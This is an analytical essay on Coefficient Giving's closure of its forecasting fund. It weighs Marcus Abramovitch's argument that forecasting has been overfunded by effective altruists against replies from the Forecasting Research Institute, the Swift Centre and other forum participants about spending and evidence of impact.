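Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the closure in either of its notices. A general shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason, since its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025 and raised its total giving by more than 50%. The forecasting fund's $15.9 million would have been less than 2% of the 2025 total.

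Closing the fund also reduced the money for AI forecasters, so a preference for them over human forecasters does not by itself explain the decision. Coefficient Giving could have acted on that preference by keeping the fund open and carrying out its plan. It may have concluded that forecasting of any kind did too little good, that companies would build AI forecasters without charity, or that AI risk was urgent enough to deserve the staff's time. The known facts fit all three explanations.

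The change also partly restored the arrangement from before August 2023, when a team working on AI handled the forecasting grants. In the forum discussion, one participant thought the change would make the grants more useful because forecasting proposals would have to meet the same standard as others. But a forecasting project on African conflicts or malaria may find it harder to get support, because it now has to seek money from a fund for that subject instead of from forecasting staff.

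Marcus Abramovitch, a critic of forecasting grants who welcomed the closure, expected Coefficient Giving to spend at least $5 million on forecasting in each of 2026 and 2027. Spending of $5 million would be a fall of more than two-thirds from 2025. But one award to the Forecasting Research Institute made up all but $5.8 million of the 2025 total, so other grants might fall only slightly.

### Abramovitch's case, and how much was spent

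In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch argues that effective altruists have spent a great deal on forecasting, have little to show for it, and continue because it has become part of their culture. He was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and made tens of thousands of dollars on real-money markets, and he points out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. He had kept a draft of the post for three years. By the time readers were discussing it, the fund had already closed.

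He puts effective altruist spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million. Open Philanthropy's known grants totaled about $46 million by late 2025, including the AI-risk program's awards. The rest would have to come from other funders and from investments in companies such as Manifold, which he also counts.

Some of Abramovitch's figures for individual organizations are more accurate than others. Metaculus received about $11.9 million from Open Philanthropy over several years, which fits his "millions of dollars per year". The Forecasting Research Institute received about $18 million, a little short of his "10s of millions". But Sage's two main grants totaled only $1.1 million, and one of them was for explaining AI to the public. The Swift Centre replied that it had never received millions, and Abramovitch agreed to correct the post.

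Another participant estimated that forecasting received about $10 million a year of the money for AI and long-term risks, and considered this amount reasonable. The estimate seems too low for 2025, when the fund alone gave $15.9 million. The same person made a better objection to Abramovitch's comparisons with malaria nets and cage-free hens, arguing that most forecasting money comes from donors who want to reduce long-term risks, and that if they stopped funding forecasting, they would probably fund other work on those risks.

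Abramovitch also thinks businesses would have built forecasting platforms anyway. Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars, and he puts total trading on prediction markets at around $500 billion a year. Much of this trading is on basketball players' statistics or Bitcoin prices over the next five minutes, and he considers such bets useless to anyone trying to improve the world.

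Markets are also poorly suited to distant questions, because traders must tie up their money until the answer is known. Suppose an event ten years away has a 50% chance of happening, and a contract pays $1 if it does. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay only about 34 cents for the contract (0.5 / 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 0.34), so its price would be well below the event's actual probability. Some markets pay interest to reduce this problem, but long-range questions still attract few traders. So while the success of commercial markets is a good argument against subsidizing another general platform, it is a weak argument against paying people to answer questions about 2040.

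One participant suggested asking three smart people instead of building a crowd. An economist who studies forecasts of research results replied that asking three people is itself forecasting, and that research can show how to do it better. In the economist's data, averaging several people's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remaining error by another 60%, which together would leave about 16% of the original error. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five to ten forecasts. But the people in that study often knew the subject well, so a general platform might not get the same improvement on technical questions.

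### Whether forecasts changed any decisions

Abramovitch's most important claim is that nobody can point to a forecast that demonstrably improved an important decision. Supporters might defend the grants as long shots, a few of which could succeed well enough to justify the rest. Abramovitch accepts that strategy but says it requires funders to stop when the successes don't come.

Josh Rosenberg, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, agreed with many of the criticisms and said the field's impact had fallen far short of what he had hoped. But he gave several examples of its influence. The most specific one that outsiders can partly check involves the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants expected AI to reach near-perfect scores on most existing tests within a few years, and their disagreement about AI's dangers had little to do with progress on those tests.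 Rosenberg says these findings helped prompt Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better tests, and that the funder's public announcement cites the tournament.

This is evidence that the research affected a decision, but the institute's own funder made that decision and was already interested in forecasting. The evidence also doesn't show whether the new tests made anyone safer.

Rosenberg's other public evidence is mostly citations of the institute's work by the International AI Safety Report, RAND and major newspapers. These citations show that writers found the research useful, but not that an official or a company acted differently because of it.

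The claims about influencing AI companies' safety policies and advising US security officials would matter most, but they are the hardest to check. Rosenberg also says the institute has given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office and the British government's technology department. The lack of public proof doesn't show that he is wrong, because confidential advice can have large effects. But a donor choosing between this work and malaria nets can't give much weight to results that outsiders can't examine.

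Even a forecast that clearly changed a decision may not have improved it. One participant said research on the difficulty of growing meat from cells had shifted millions of dollars to better options, such as campaigns for cage-free hens. Another doubted whether that research had moved people's views in the right direction.

Rosenberg thinks forecasting should be compared with think tanks and public data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also widespread and hard to measure. This is a fairer comparison than malaria nets, though he admits that most attempts to measure think tanks' impact have disappointed him. If forecasts made Coefficient Giving's $1 billion of grants 1.6% more effective, the improvement would be worth about as much as the fund spent in 2025. Nobody could reliably detect such a small change, so a failure to see gains is weak evidence that there weren't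 any. But the same reasoning could justify almost any cheap research program, so it isn't much of an argument for this one.

A researcher at Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge. That is a reasonable defense of the Forecasting Research Institute, which had existed for a little over three years, but a weaker defense of the field as a whole, which Open Philanthropy had been funding for more than a decade.

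### A tool in search of a problem

Abramovitch compares forecasting to blockchain. In both cases, he argues, people became attached to a tool and then looked for uses for it, when they should have started with a problem and chosen whatever tool solved it. Most of the funding went to platforms, software and research. He thinks this supports his argument, because funders who really needed forecasts would have hired forecasting teams or paid for answers to important questions.

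The Swift Centre largely agreed with this criticism of the spending, but argued that funders had concluded forecasting had no value without ever paying for the applied work that could have shown it. Open Philanthropy did fund some of this work. It gave the centre itself $200,000 for workshops with British policymakers, and paid $33,000 for a forecasting session at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a security think tank. But these two grants made up only 1.6% of the forecasting program's listed awards since 2024.

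Given the Swift Centre's argument, the fund's record doesn't settle whether applied forecasting works. But the argument doesn't show that more applied work would have succeeded, and the centre has a stake in the answer.

The Founders Pledge researcher, who is also a superforecaster, divided forecasting grants by what they are supposed to achieve:

- more accurate forecasts, through new methods and experiments;
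- wider use of forecasting, for example through new platforms;
- forecasting practices inside influential institutions;
- forecasts that many people can use.

The researcher doubted that more accuracy was worth paying for, because no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. If a disaster would cost $100 million and has a 65% chance of happening, preventing it is worth up to $65 million. An official relying on a forecast of 63% would make the wrong decision only if prevention cost between $63 million and $65 million, and the mistake would cost at most $2 million on average.

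The same two-point difference matters far more if the disaster is human extinction. Much of the fund's interest was in such catastrophes, where better accuracy could still be valuable but is also hardest to measure.

The researcher had more hope for forecasting inside institutions, where the process might improve how colleagues reason. This partly answers the complaint that forecasting is a tool in search of a problem, since poor reasoning in important institutions is a real problem. But funders would need to test whether forecasting improves reasoning more than other methods do. The economist in the discussion was planning a randomized trial of how forecasts affect decisions.

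None of Abramovitch's premises requires AI to forecast better than people. If officials ignore forecasts, using AI to produce them would only lower their cost. Rosenberg nevertheless saw cheaper forecasts as a reason for optimism, and the economist suggested that AI systems might use forecasts in their own work even if people don't.

### Forecasting as a cultural habit

Abramovitch says forecasting continues to get funding because effective altruists enjoy it. In his view, it lets them compete, bet on their beliefs and be right when others are wrong, while feeling that they are improving the world's knowledge. His example is someone who moves a market from 57% to 53% and counts this as useful work. He estimates that people have put thousands of person-years into forecasting and related activities, but doesn't show how he reached that number.

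Several people who disagreed with his conclusion accepted part of this. The Founders Pledge researcher thought forecasting had more status among effective altruists than the evidence justified. Another participant had seen prediction markets affect what people in two offices chose to research. Someone else had seen no evidence that people who bet on their beliefs were right more often than people who didn't.

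A grant that people don't look at closely out of habit may still be worthwhile. Demand from outside the community would be better evidence of value. The Swift Centre has paying clients, and one participant said AI companies pay the Forecasting Research Institute for forecasts they use to plan safety tests. These clients have reason to spend their money well, although AI companies share many people and ideas with effective altruism.

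Coefficient Giving's decision to close the fund also counts somewhat against the cultural explanation. If habit alone had sustained the funding, the largest known funder probably wouldn't have closed a fund just after planning a new round of grants.

### Improving institutions after the fund

In 2022, effective altruists usually presented forecasting as a way to improve the decisions of governments and other institutions, whatever the subject. By 2026, funding for forecasting depended more on its connection with AI. Besides the changes at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker EA Funds decided to replace its Long-Term Future Fund with one focused on AI. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* lists forecasting as a supporting field for work on AI safety and governance. For now, the new fund will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI.

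Rosenberg's reply mentions 80,000 Hours mainly for its use of AI timelines in career advice. That use of forecasting helps individuals choose careers but doesn't change how a government makes decisions.

A Swift Centre forecaster complained in the forum discussion that almost nobody funds work to help institutions think better. The forecaster had recently heard an employee of a very large technology company describe a badly dysfunctional decision process. Fixing such a process is unlikely to bring quick results, and most organizations have more urgent things to do. The forecaster saw forecasting as one attempt to solve the much larger and neglected problem of how groups can make better decisions.
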